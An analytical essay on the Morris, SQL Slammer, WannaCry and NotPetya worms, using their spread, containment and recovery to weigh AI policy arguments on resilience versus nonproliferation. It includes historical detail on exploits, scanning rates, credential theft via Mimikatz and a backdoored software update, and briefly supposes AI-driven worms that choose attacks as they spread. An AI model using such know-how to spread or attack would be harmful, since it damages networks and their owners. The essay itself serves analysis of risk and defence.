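# Computer worms as evidence on recovering from fast-spreading automated harms

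## The four outbreaks and the question they bear on

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without a person's help. The first to cause a general emergency on the internet was the Morris worm of 1988. SQL Slammer followed in 2003, and WannaCry and NotPetya came within weeks of each other in 2017. All four spread faster than people could respond, but most of what they disrupted recovered. Universities reconnected their computers, banks restarted their cash machines, and the ports that NotPetya had paralysed began moving containers again.

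That history now figures in an argument about artificial intelligence. If society can absorb a fast automated attack and repair the damage, governments may not need to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and could focus on recovery instead. Whether the four outbreaks support this argument depends on what limited the harm from each worm and how much of that harm people repaired.

### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and payload

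WannaCry is a convenient example because different people made different parts of it. Windows computers share files through a protocol called Server Message Block. The first version of that protocol had a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something it should not. This one let an outsider run programs on the machine. A vulnerability harms nobody until someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into a machine. According to *NotPetya* (2021), a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit for this vulnerability, called EternalBlue, and kept it secret for five years. In April 2017 a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked it.

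By then Microsoft, which had reportedly been warned, had released a patch for newer versions of Windows. A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines where someone installs it. Millions of machines still lacked Microsoft's patch when WannaCry's makers combined EternalBlue with code for finding more victims and added a payload, the part of a worm that does something other than spread. WannaCry's payload encrypted the victim's files and displayed a demand for money to unlock them.

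A worm can do harm without a payload. Slammer had none, but it flooded networks with copies of itself. The same exploit can also deliver very different payloads. NotPetya used EternalBlue too, but its payload was a wiper, which makes data unrecoverable whether or not it displays a ransom demand. How far a worm spreads is therefore weak evidence of how badly it damages the machines it reaches.

Some writers use the word "worm" more loosely. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the AI policy group GovAI, includes programs that spread only when someone opens an email attachment, such as ILOVEYOU, which infected some 50 million machines in 2000. Its table of major attacks, which draws on a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, lists 17 worms from 1999 to 2017, each with at least one public claim of more than $800 million in damage.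 Only seven of them could spread without any action by a user, and of those seven, only WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted, erased or corrupted data. The modern record of worms that were both fully automatic and destructive is therefore a weak basis for any general claim about recovery, because it consists of two cases, a few weeks apart, that relied on the same leaked exploit.

### The outbreaks in brief

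Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the first of the four worms. Its release came at around 6 PM Eastern time on 2 November 1988, according to Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, and it could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running versions of the Berkeley Unix operating system. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, list its ways in: a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail, a bug in a service called finger, weak passwords, and machines that accepted each other's users without asking for a password. The US Congress's audit office put the toll at up to 6,000 computers within hours in GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), on an internet of about 60,000. That figure is a ceiling; Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". A faulty check let the worm infect the same machine again and again,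 and the overload gave it away. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It destroyed no data. (Eichin and Rochlis, like GAO, call it a virus, but it fits the definition of a worm.)

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Its author remains unknown. The worm exploited a vulnerability in Microsoft's SQL Server database software for which a patch already existed, and it could infect a machine with a single packet. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a lower bound, and found that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were filtering its traffic within an hour. This relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine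 it could. Side effects included cancelled flights, cash-machine failures and trouble with the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. Halstead and Righetti put the number of infected machines at about 230,000 and attribute the worm to North Korea, which apparently wanted the ransom money. The outbreak ended early because the worm had a kill switch, a condition in its code that made it stop once met. Each copy checked whether a certain nonsense web address was live. About seven hours in, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, and copies that could reach it no longer encrypted anything. Steinberg and colleagues say WannaCry infected up to 10,000 computers an hour. That speed and the total of 230,000 can't both be right, because 230,000 machines in seven hours is an average of more than 30,000 an hour.

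NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The suspected attacker was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The attackers planted it in an update to M.E.Doc, tax software that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used. Inside a network it spread through EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, so it could also take over machines patched against EternalBlue. Some Ukrainian networks went down in seconds. The usual total of about 670,000 infected machines is poorly sourced. Halstead and Righetti trace it to one anonymous expert at a security vendor, who guessed from the cases he had worked on that Ukraine had 500,000 infections. They scale that figure up using Ukraine's estimated share of the total. Nobody found a switch that turned NotPetya off everywhere. It spread within networks rather than between them across the open internet, so it stopped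 when it ran out of machines in a network or when staff cut the connections. At the Danish shipping company Maersk, that took about two hours.

| | Morris | SQL Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 November 1988 | 25 January 2003 | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Source | Robert Tappan Morris | Unknown | North Korea (attributed) | Russia's GRU (attributed) |
| Way in | Mail and finger flaws, weak passwords, trusted machines | Flaw in SQL Server | EternalBlue | M.E.Doc update, then EternalBlue and stolen passwords |
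| Machines | Up to 6,000 | At least 75,000 | About 230,000 | About 670,000 (weak estimate) |
| Speed | Across the US in hours | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Total reached in about 7 hours | Whole networks in seconds to minutes |
| Payload | None | None | Encrypted files | Wiper posing as ransomware |
| End | Experts removed it from most sites in 2 days | Ran out of machines; filters cut the traffic | Kill switch | Ran through the networks it had entered, or staff disconnected them |

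### Resilience and nonproliferation

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform the economy, but over decades, and people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They therefore favour a policy of resilience and write that "Policymakers should reject nonproliferation". Nonproliferation seeks to "limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI capabilities". It includes export controls, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them without the developer's servers. Resilience is based on the expectation that capabilities will spread anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor take their definition of it from Marchant and Stevens,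 who have written on governing emerging technologies and call it "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". The work begins before any harm occurs, in order to reduce the damage.

They give two main reasons. The first is that nonproliferation will not last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive to achieve the same effect. The second is that nonproliferation makes failure worse. If everyone depends on models from a handful of companies, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it, and a society that has relied on restricting access to capabilities has few other defenses after a leak.

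They also concede that some of the measures they favour, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever arrived. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. They write that an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss", and they propose preventing any one system from gaining such reach.

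The body of the 2025 essay mentions worms only once. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Windows worms of the 2000s as a classic example of the danger of a software monoculture, a population of computers so alike that one exploit works on most of them. They use the example to warn about concentration, not to discuss recovery.

The same two writers made the comparison with AI a year later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The internet brought new kinds of attack, including worms, that caused billions of dollars in damage. The two argue that society responded "not by restricting access to computers or the internet" but with payments to people who reported vulnerabilities, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching. They admit that the change was neither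 smooth nor painless, and that attackers had the upper hand for a time. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. But they object that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a restriction would provide little extra time, and any it did provide should be spent on defence.

This seems broadly right as an account of how computer security improved. But everything on their list makes the next worm less likely to get in, and none of it restores a disk that a worm has already wiped. Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience there as the capacity to "withstand and adapt to harm", and speak of responding to AI risks and recovering from them, so the word covers both hardening and repair. Their worm example is evidence only about hardening. It shows that defences can catch up over years, after several bad outbreaks, which doesn't help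 if the first bad outbreak does damage that nobody can undo.

Repair depends on the legibility and recoverability of the harm. A harm is legible if defenders can find out what the harmful process is doing and what it will do next. It is recoverable if they can restore what it damaged at a bearable cost and in a reasonable time. The worms of 1988 to 2017 were short, fixed programs that ran on machines with owners, many of whom kept backups. An AI-driven worm, which uses a language model to choose and devise its attacks as it spreads, may not be as easy to understand or clean up after.

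The history of EternalBlue can be read as support for Narayanan and Kapoor, but also as a reply to them. The NSA tried to keep a dangerous capability to itself, failed, and left defenders less prepared for it, which is the brittleness they describe. Yet in the five years before the leak, no one used EternalBlue in a worm that wrecked hospitals and shipping lines, and within about two months after it, there were two such worms. Halstead and Righetti treat the episode as an unusual natural experiment and conclude that the difficulty of building exploits this powerful is the main thing preventing such attacks. On that reading, scarcity provided much of the protection before the leak. The two readings are compatible, so the worms don't settle the matter for either side.

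The question is therefore how far the four outbreaks support relying on recovery instead of prevention for harms that AI might cause at similar or greater speed.

### Restored, lost for good, never damaged

Answering this question requires distinguishing three possible outcomes for a computer, file or service in an outbreak. People may restore it after the worm damages or disables it. It may be lost for good, as when a wiper erases the only copy of a file. Or it may escape damage, for example because the computer's owner had installed the patch, the computer ran a different operating system, the worm had no payload, or someone triggered a kill switch before the worm arrived.

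A month after an outbreak, a restored machine and one that was never damaged are both working, but only the restored one is evidence about recovery. A recovery rate is the share of damaged things that people managed to restore, so things that escaped damage count in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

Ukraine in 2017 shows how far survival and recovery rates can differ. A government official there claimed that NotPetya wiped 10 percent of all the country's computers and that half of those were beyond recovery. The claim is rough and hard to verify, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police said of the cost estimates circulating at the time that nobody yet knew exactly what the program had done. If the claim is right, then of every 100 computers, 90 escaped, five were wiped but recovered, and five were lost. The survival rate among all computers is then 95 percent, mostly because the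 worm didn't reach most of them, while the recovery rate among those it wiped is 50 percent.

The Morris worm is a purer case. It erased nothing, so the two days of work went into removing the program and getting machines running again rather than restoring data. GAO concluded that a few changes to the code could have caused widespread damage. Had Morris made them, the same experts would have faced a different task, and their success in November 1988 is little evidence of how they would have done. Slammer's victims never had to test their database backups either. The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that WannaCry's kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Even allowing for repeats, that is far more than the number of machines that anyone had to repair.

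Advocates of resilience can fairly claim these escapes as successes up to a point, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience includes "minimizing the severity of harm when it does occur". But it matters who limited the harm. An administrator who installs patches, or divides a company's network so that an infection in one office cannot reach the next, has done something that others can copy and that may work against the next worm. When the attacker limited the harm, as with Slammer's missing payload or Morris's choice to leave files alone, defenders cannot take credit for it or count on it again. WannaCry's kill switch falls in between, since the attackers put it there and a defender used it.

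A real recovery can also depend on this sort of luck. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. But NotPetya had knocked out its domain controllers, the servers that hold the accounts and permissions of an organisation's Windows network, and the company had planned to use the working ones to restore any that failed. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk found only one intact, in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline during the attack.

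## How worms spread and why some slowed themselves

Accidents like the power cut in Ghana also affected how the worms spread. Several worms contained programming mistakes, and one clogged the networks it was travelling through. An equation from epidemiology can estimate how fast a worm spreads when nothing gets in its way, which gives a baseline for judging how much these problems slowed the worms.

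### The epidemic model

Slammer spread by random scanning, as did Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever was there. Most of these attempts, or scans, failed because no machine used the address or the machine there wasn't vulnerable.

The standard derivation comes from Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*. Let V be the number of vulnerable machines and i the share of them that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when hardly any others carry the worm. Later, a share i of the vulnerable machines it hits will already have the worm, so it gains only K(1 − i) new victims per hour. With iV infected machines scanning, the worm gains iV × K(1 − i) ×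 dt machines in a short time dt. Dividing by V and dt gives

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

i(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, nearly every vulnerable machine that a scan hits is still uninfected, so infections grow exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Well after T, most hits land on machines that already have the worm, so the number of infections levels off.

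The model assumes that every infected machine scans at the same rate and chooses addresses truly at random, that no firewalls block the scans, and that nobody patches, cleans or disconnects anything during the outbreak. A measured curve that falls below the model's is therefore a sign that something slowed the worm.

K depends on how fast the worm scans and how common its victims are. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives K = rV/A, where r is the number of scans per infected machine per unit of time, V is the number of vulnerable machines, and A is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion on the internet of the time. Slammer had at least 75,000 vulnerable machines, or one in every 57,000 addresses. Early on, each copy made about 4,000 scans a second, so it found a victim roughly every 14 seconds. Infections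 doubled faster than that, about every 10 seconds, because each new victim began scanning at once.

This is close to the doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, that Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Sapphire was another name for Slammer). They also put K at 7 per minute and treat the two figures as equivalent, but at that rate 8.5 seconds is the time one copy needs to find one victim, and the doubling time would be 5.9 seconds. Little depends on which doubling time is right.

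Starting from one copy, a worm needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000 machines, since 2 to the power of 16 is 65,536. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, that takes about 140 seconds. This estimate is slightly too short, because growth slows as fewer uninfected machines remain. Under the full equation, Slammer reaches half of its victims after 140 seconds and 90 percent after about 165. With the shorter doubling time, it would reach 90 percent in just under two minutes.

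The same arithmetic works for Code Red. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) simulates it with 358 scans a minute and 360,000 vulnerable machines, which implies a K of 1.8 per hour. Staniford and colleagues had found the same value by fitting the curve to the hourly number of scans that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | SQL Slammer, January 2003 |
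|---|---|---|
| Scans per second from each infected machine | About 6 | About 4,000 |
| Vulnerable machines | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 |
| K | 1.8 per hour | About 250 per hour |
| Doubling time in the model | 23 minutes | 10 seconds |
| From one copy to half of all victims, in the model | About 7 hours | Under 3 minutes |

### Slammer against the model

Slammer was fast because it fit in a single 404-byte packet, which infected a machine without any exchange of messages. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection would carry them. Moore and colleagues saw a peak rate of 26,000 scans a second from a single machine. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for an answer or a timeout, so it spent most of its time idle.

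That speed also put less common software at risk. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to write a scanning worm for a program on 20,000 machines or fewer, because random scans would seldom find a vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect that many machines in under an hour.

Weaver, Staniford and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* that the measurements closely matched the model for about the first 40 seconds. A single copy would have produced only about 26 infections in that time, so either the worm started on several machines or the measured curve begins some way into the outbreak. Slammer then fell behind the model. If 75,000 machines had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million scans a second, but the actual total reached its full rate of a little over 55 million after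 about three minutes.

The missing scans never left the networks they started in. An infected server could usually send more traffic than its site's internet link could carry, so a few copies were enough to fill the link. Further infections behind the same link had to share it and added almost nothing to the worm's reach. Some networks failed altogether under the load.

Congestion slowed Slammer down but probably saved very few machines. At 55 million scans a second, the infected machines together sent as many scans every 78 seconds as there are internet addresses. Even if every vulnerable machine had still been clean at the three-minute mark, random scanning at that rate would have found 90 percent of them in another three minutes. This fits the measured result, in which Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Congestion therefore delayed the worm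 by a few minutes, and no human defender was in a position to use that time.

Operators did block the network port that Slammer used, but too late to explain the gap between the model and the measurements. Weaver and colleagues say that a substantial response took two to three hours, on a Friday night in the United States. Yet Slammer was unusually easy to block, because little else of importance used its port. Moore and colleagues note that if it had spread through the port for web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a useful response had to come within 30 seconds to a minute, and only an automatic defence could have acted that fast.

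### Mistakes in choosing addresses

Slammer's code for generating random addresses also had mistakes, so each copy kept cycling through only part of the internet. Many copies would never have scanned certain networks, however long they ran.

Each copy took its starting point from the number of milliseconds since its machine had last booted, which scattered the copies across the different cycles. Together they covered the address space fairly evenly, whereas if they had all followed the same cycle, they could not have reached large parts of the internet. Weaver and colleagues conclude that the bugs "did not limit spread much". They do note that many copies never scanned their own local network, which made the worm a little slower to find machines behind a firewall once it had got through.

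The mistakes barely slowed the worm, but they made infected machines harder for researchers to find. Researchers track a scanning worm by watching blocks of unused addresses, where any traffic is suspicious. Many Slammer copies never scanned those blocks, which is one reason the count of 74,856 infected addresses is only a lower bound. Researchers could list the machines infected by earlier worms by recording who scanned a large network, but for Slammer they would have had to watch networks in every cycle.

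Code Red's first version, which appeared on 13 July 2001, had a similar bug with a much greater effect. Its random number generator started from the same fixed value on every machine, so every copy ran the same set of about a hundred address sequences in parallel. Each newly infected machine began with addresses that earlier copies had already tried. Extra copies therefore contributed almost nothing, and infections grew linearly instead of exponentially. According to Staniford and colleagues, this version never infected many machines.

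This bug did more to contain an outbreak than any other in these worms, and its effect lasted six days. On 19 July a second version began to spread. It was almost the same program with the generator repaired, and it infected more than 359,000 machines that day.

### Code Red's stopping date

The second version was deliberately written to stop trying to spread at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July, which was seven in the evening US Central time. By then this hardly mattered, because on the curve that Staniford and colleagues fitted, the worm had infected half of its victims just before noon Central time and 99 percent by about half past two.

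The stop was not permanent either, because some infected machines had wrong clocks and went on scanning. They kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again. This time K was only about 0.7 per hour. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues attribute the slower spread to a smaller V, since people had apparently fixed somewhat more than half of the vulnerable machines in the intervening 11 days. In the model, that lengthens the doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour. The fixes slowed the second wave but did not prevent it. Code Red then returned every month, and for a while it grew stronger each time. Staniford and colleagues could not say why, though they suspected new installations of Windows 2000 server, which included the vulnerable web server by default.

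A stopping date can work. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same vulnerability, died out on 1 October 2001, as its author had intended, but defenders had no control over that decision.

### The Morris worm's reinfection rule

The Morris worm found most of its targets in files on the machines it had entered, such as lists of trusted computers, so the random-scanning model describes it poorly. Its weakness was that it infected the same machines over and over.

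Morris had tried to prevent this. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. However, the reverse-engineered code gave each copy a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check and becoming, in Spafford's word, "immortal". Spafford guessed at the time that this was a precaution against harmless programs that defenders might run to pose as an existing copy. The court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* give the same motive but describe the rule slightly differently. In their version, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes" when checking for an existing copy.

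The usual story blames the overload on this ratio, and Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, also calls it the likely primary cause. But the check had other faults, and Eichin and Rochlis give those more attention:

- A copy that lost the draw did not quit at once. It went on attacking other machines and guessing passwords for some time.
- When several copies started within the same few seconds, only one of them could take part in later checks. The rest ran on indefinitely.
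- On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could time out, and the new copy then stayed. The more copies a machine was running, the worse the check worked.

Seeley adds that new copies did not inherit the list of machines already infected, so they soon attacked the machine they had come from. Spafford found a further error that could make every copy, on each pass through its main loop, infect another machine on the local network.

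The one-in-seven rule would probably have overloaded machines even without these faults. If one reinfection in seven leaves a permanent copy, and each permanent copy causes more reinfections, the number of copies still grows exponentially, but more slowly. The other faults help explain why machines became overloaded so quickly.

Seeley's log from the University of Utah shows how quickly the worm could disable a machine. The worm infected the computer science department's central computer at 8:49 PM Pacific time. The computer's load average, the number of jobs running or waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It had reached 5 by 9:21 and 16 by 10:01. At 10:06, 77 minutes after the infection, the machine reached its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, a staff member, killed the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 reinfection had pushed the load to 27. He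 shut the machine down at 10:49. At 11:21 the load reached 37, although he had been killing copies continuously.

### How overload exposed the worm and delayed the cure

Morris tried to hide his program by running it under the name of an ordinary command interpreter, deleting its files and regularly changing its process number. The overload made these measures useless, and Eichin and Rochlis consider the reinfection flaws critical to the worm's "failure".

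People did not always recognize a worm at first. At the MIT Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais noticed strange processes late on the first evening and took them for a local program that had run out of control. His group killed them and went out for dinner. They worked out only afterwards that the program was arriving from outside by mail.

Overload also made the worm harder to fight. Administrators had to investigate on machines that barely responded. One at MIT got a single line of output from a diagnostic command before he gave up. Many sites reacted by shutting off their mail or disconnecting from the internet. Disconnecting protected the sites that did it, but shutting off mail did not, because the worm had other ways in. Both measures delayed messages about how to stop the worm.

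Andy Sudduth at Harvard posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 AM Eastern time on 3 November, with three steps to prevent further spread. It got stuck at a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis. The message took nearly two days to reach its intended mailing list, according to Seeley and the time stamps that Eichin and Rochlis reprint, although Eichin and Rochlis write of a 20-hour delay. The first fixes from Berkeley, ready by 5 AM on 3 November, also travelled slowly because so many sites had disconnected from the network. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected, which let them work on the worm together.

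### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The figure of up to 6,000 infected machines, which GAO later repeated, comes from a television interview. On 3 November, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who helped run MIT's computing, told a Boston news crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers, a number from a conference presentation the month before. They also estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 computers. Applying that rate to all 60,000 gives 6,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were part of the MIT effort, call the infection rate "a pure guess".

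Journalists applied the guess to the whole internet. Some explained that this gave a possible total of 6,000 machines, while others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000. The number is still in use. Toohey (2025) repeats it as a fact in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*.

The estimate of 6,000 infected machines may not be far off. Paul Flaherty at Stanford reported during the outbreak that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, which he numbered at about 2,500. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than a thousand infections, so a total in the thousands is plausible. But nobody counted 6,000 machines. The figure was calculated from a guess about what share of the internet was infected, so it can't be used as evidence for that share.

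### What a careful author could have removed

The Morris worm's reinfection faults and Code Red's fixed seed were accidents that more careful programmers would have avoided. Someone corrected Code Red's seed in less than a week, so the web servers that the first version missed had escaped damage only temporarily. Slammer's faulty random number generator was also an accident, but it hardly slowed the worm. Code Red's stopping date was deliberate, and another author could have left it out.

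Two of the limits on how worms spread were physical. A worm can infect only machines that have the vulnerability it uses, and it can send only as much traffic as the network will carry. No worm author can get around either limit, but these limits offered little protection. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, and congestion delayed it by only minutes.

Noise is a more useful limit, though a worm's author can partly remove it. Defenders could detect Slammer because it never stopped scanning. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Reducing noise during the spread is harder, because a random-scanning worm that scans at half the rate takes twice as long to reach the same share of its victims. At Code Red's six scans a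 second, Slammer would have needed about 30 hours to infect half of its victims, which would have given people time to install patches and filters.

That trade-off between speed and stealth applies only to worms that have to search blindly for targets. The Morris worm read most of its targets from files, and NotPetya spread inside networks it had already entered, so neither had to scan billions of addresses.

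## Which machines a worm could reach

A worm can infect a computer only if it has a network path to that computer and the computer has the right software and sometimes the right processor. The computer must also lack the patch, unless the worm has another way in. In all four outbreaks, these conditions prevented the worm from infecting most of the world's computers.

### The software each worm could attack

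The Morris worm carried two versions of its main program, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. When it entered a machine through the mail program, it transferred both versions and tried each without checking which kind of computer it had reached. Eichin and Rochlis explain that neither version would run on any other kind of computer, although the attempt used some of the machine's resources.

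The attack on the finger service was narrower still. Suns and VAXes had the same bug, but the worm exploited it with VAX machine instructions, so the attack failed on Suns. Ultrix, Digital's version of Unix, had no finger server in its production releases, and its then-current release had the mail program's debugging feature turned off. Eichin and Rochlis conclude that most machines on the network were never in danger, even though the worm attacked the internet's most common operating system and its two most popular types of computer.

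The worm also guessed passwords, using a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's own spelling dictionary. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that this quickly broke more than half of the passwords at some sites. Even with the right password, the worm could infect only a Sun or a VAX.

Slammer could infect only machines running Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 or the Desktop Engine (MSDE), a smaller version that many software makers built into their own products. Panko (2003), in *Slammer*, describes how this left many owners unaware that their machines were vulnerable. At least two security programs installed MSDE by default. The US Department of Veterans Affairs warned that some photographic, pharmaceutical and medical equipment contained the affected code. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on his corporate network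 were vulnerable.

Microsoft had sold more than a million copies of SQL Server, so the 75,000 or more machines that Slammer infected were probably a small share of those running it. Patches and firewalls presumably protected many of the others.

WannaCry exploited a flaw that many versions of Windows shared, but the worm succeeded mainly on Windows 7. The security company Kaspersky estimated soon after the outbreak that about 98 percent of the victims it could see ran that version. Early press coverage had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014.

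XP had the vulnerability too, but WannaCry's exploit did not work reliably on it. An exploit of this kind has to overwrite particular places in memory, and the memory layout differs between versions of Windows. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm, XP machines either stayed uninfected or crashed. A crashed machine doesn't encrypt files or spread the worm, and it usually works again after a restart, though the worm may crash it again. The payload did run on XP if someone started it by hand, so a weakness in the worm's method of entry protected these machines.

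### NotPetya's route around the patch

NotPetya attacked only Windows, but it did not need an unpatched machine to get into a company. It came in through M.E.Doc, tax software made by the Ukrainian firm Intellect Service, which had about a million business users. Steinberg and colleagues report that the attackers stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They gave themselves administrator rights, added backdoors (hidden ways in) to the firm's software updates, and used the backdoors to deliver NotPetya to customers. A business that installed M.E.Doc's updates promptly was if anything more exposed, because it received the backdoor sooner.

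From the first computer in a network, NotPetya could use EternalBlue to attack other computers that were unpatched. It also used Mimikatz, a tool that extracted the passwords Windows kept in memory so that people would not have to log in repeatedly. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, had written Mimikatz to demonstrate this weakness. Microsoft at first dismissed his warning, arguing that an attacker who could read that part of memory must already have stolen someone's login. The weakness still mattered, because control of one computer could give NotPetya passwords for many others.

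Most organisations keep their Windows accounts in one shared directory on their domain controllers. This lets employees log in at any desk and administrators repair any computer remotely. An administrator's password therefore works on every computer, whether or not it has been patched.

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and has patched all but ten. A worm that uses only EternalBlue can infect at most those ten. But if someone with administrator rights over the whole network has recently logged in to one of them, a worm that can also steal passwords may find that person's password in memory and use it to enter the other 9,990, unless something else separates those machines from the infected one.

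Maersk had weak patching as well as a shared directory. Some of its servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and its IT executives had warned about outdated systems and the lack of barriers inside the network. Maersk planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the work did not count towards the IT executives' pay. NotPetya entered through a copy of M.E.Doc on one computer in Odessa, Ukraine, spread into the company's global network and knocked out about 150 domain controllers.

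### The monoculture argument

In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security experts on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance. Dan Geer was the lead author, and Bruce Schneier was a co-author. The idea was older than the report. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer writes that credit for the word "monoculture" probably belongs to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest, who used it at a conference in 1997.

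Geer argued in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that only two kinds of computer attack could threaten a whole country. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the Fedwire payment system. Its operators can protect it by paying for duplicates and layers of defence. The other is a cascade, in which each victim becomes an attacker. Cascades spread most easily when all machines are alike, because the attacker only has to find the next machine. Geer compared this to growing a single crop, which needs ever more fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance. In computing, he argued, the work of system administrators is the hidden subsidy that keeps the monoculture going. He recommended a greater variety of platforms.

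Halstead and Righetti include the same idea in their account of what makes a destructive worm possible. They call an exploit like EternalBlue an "elite exploit", and one of their conditions is that it must work against widely used software.

Critics objected to the cost of mixing platforms. In a reply published alongside Geer's article, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft said that companies standardise to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that with several platforms they would have to develop their in-house applications separately for each. He added that an airline does not collect different types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one type. Bradner (2004) accepted that a company with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems for personal computers,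 and called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant".

In its 2003 commentary *monoculture or mass hysteria*, the analyst firm RedMonk granted that a mixed fleet might reduce the risk of a rare, very large failure, but objected that staff would have to watch for vulnerabilities in two systems instead of one.

Running a second operating system makes a company less likely to lose all its machines in the same year, but it doesn't lower the expected loss. Suppose each operating system has a 10 percent chance per year of a worm that takes down every machine running it, and a company has 10,000 machines. If they all run the same system, the expected loss is 1,000 machines a year. If half run a second system with unrelated flaws, the expected loss is still 1,000, because there are now two 10 percent chances of losing 5,000. The chance of some loss rises from 10 to 19 percent, while the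 chance of losing everything in the same year falls from 10 to 1 percent.

The split therefore doesn't reduce the company's average losses, and it makes administration more expensive. It helps much more with recovery, because the company will usually still have thousands of working machines from which to rebuild the others, unless both halves depend on the same directory.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) qualified the argument he had earlier signed. He still thought monocultures were dangerous, but noted that computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, antivirus software, patches and settings. He cited the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Storm is a weak comparison with Slammer, because it spread largely by email and needed people to open it. Schneier also thought that one system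 set up by experts was far safer than two set up by less expert staff, and that a network with two systems could be attacked through the flaws of either.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to buy desktop computers with almost identical software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the plan in October 2007. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead. The participants believed that most break-ins exploited badly configured machines, and experts can get one configuration right more easily than thousands. But they had no data on how common such break-ins were, and they expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the shared software, to which a uniform fleet is most vulnerable.

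One proposed defense was artificial diversity, in which each computer runs the same program but arranges it randomly in memory, so that an exploit built for one arrangement fails on the next machine. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. An exploit can still succeed by chance, and a failed one tends to cause a crash, which the workshop's report described as a serious drawback for systems that have to stay available in combat.

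### Both sides against the four outbreaks

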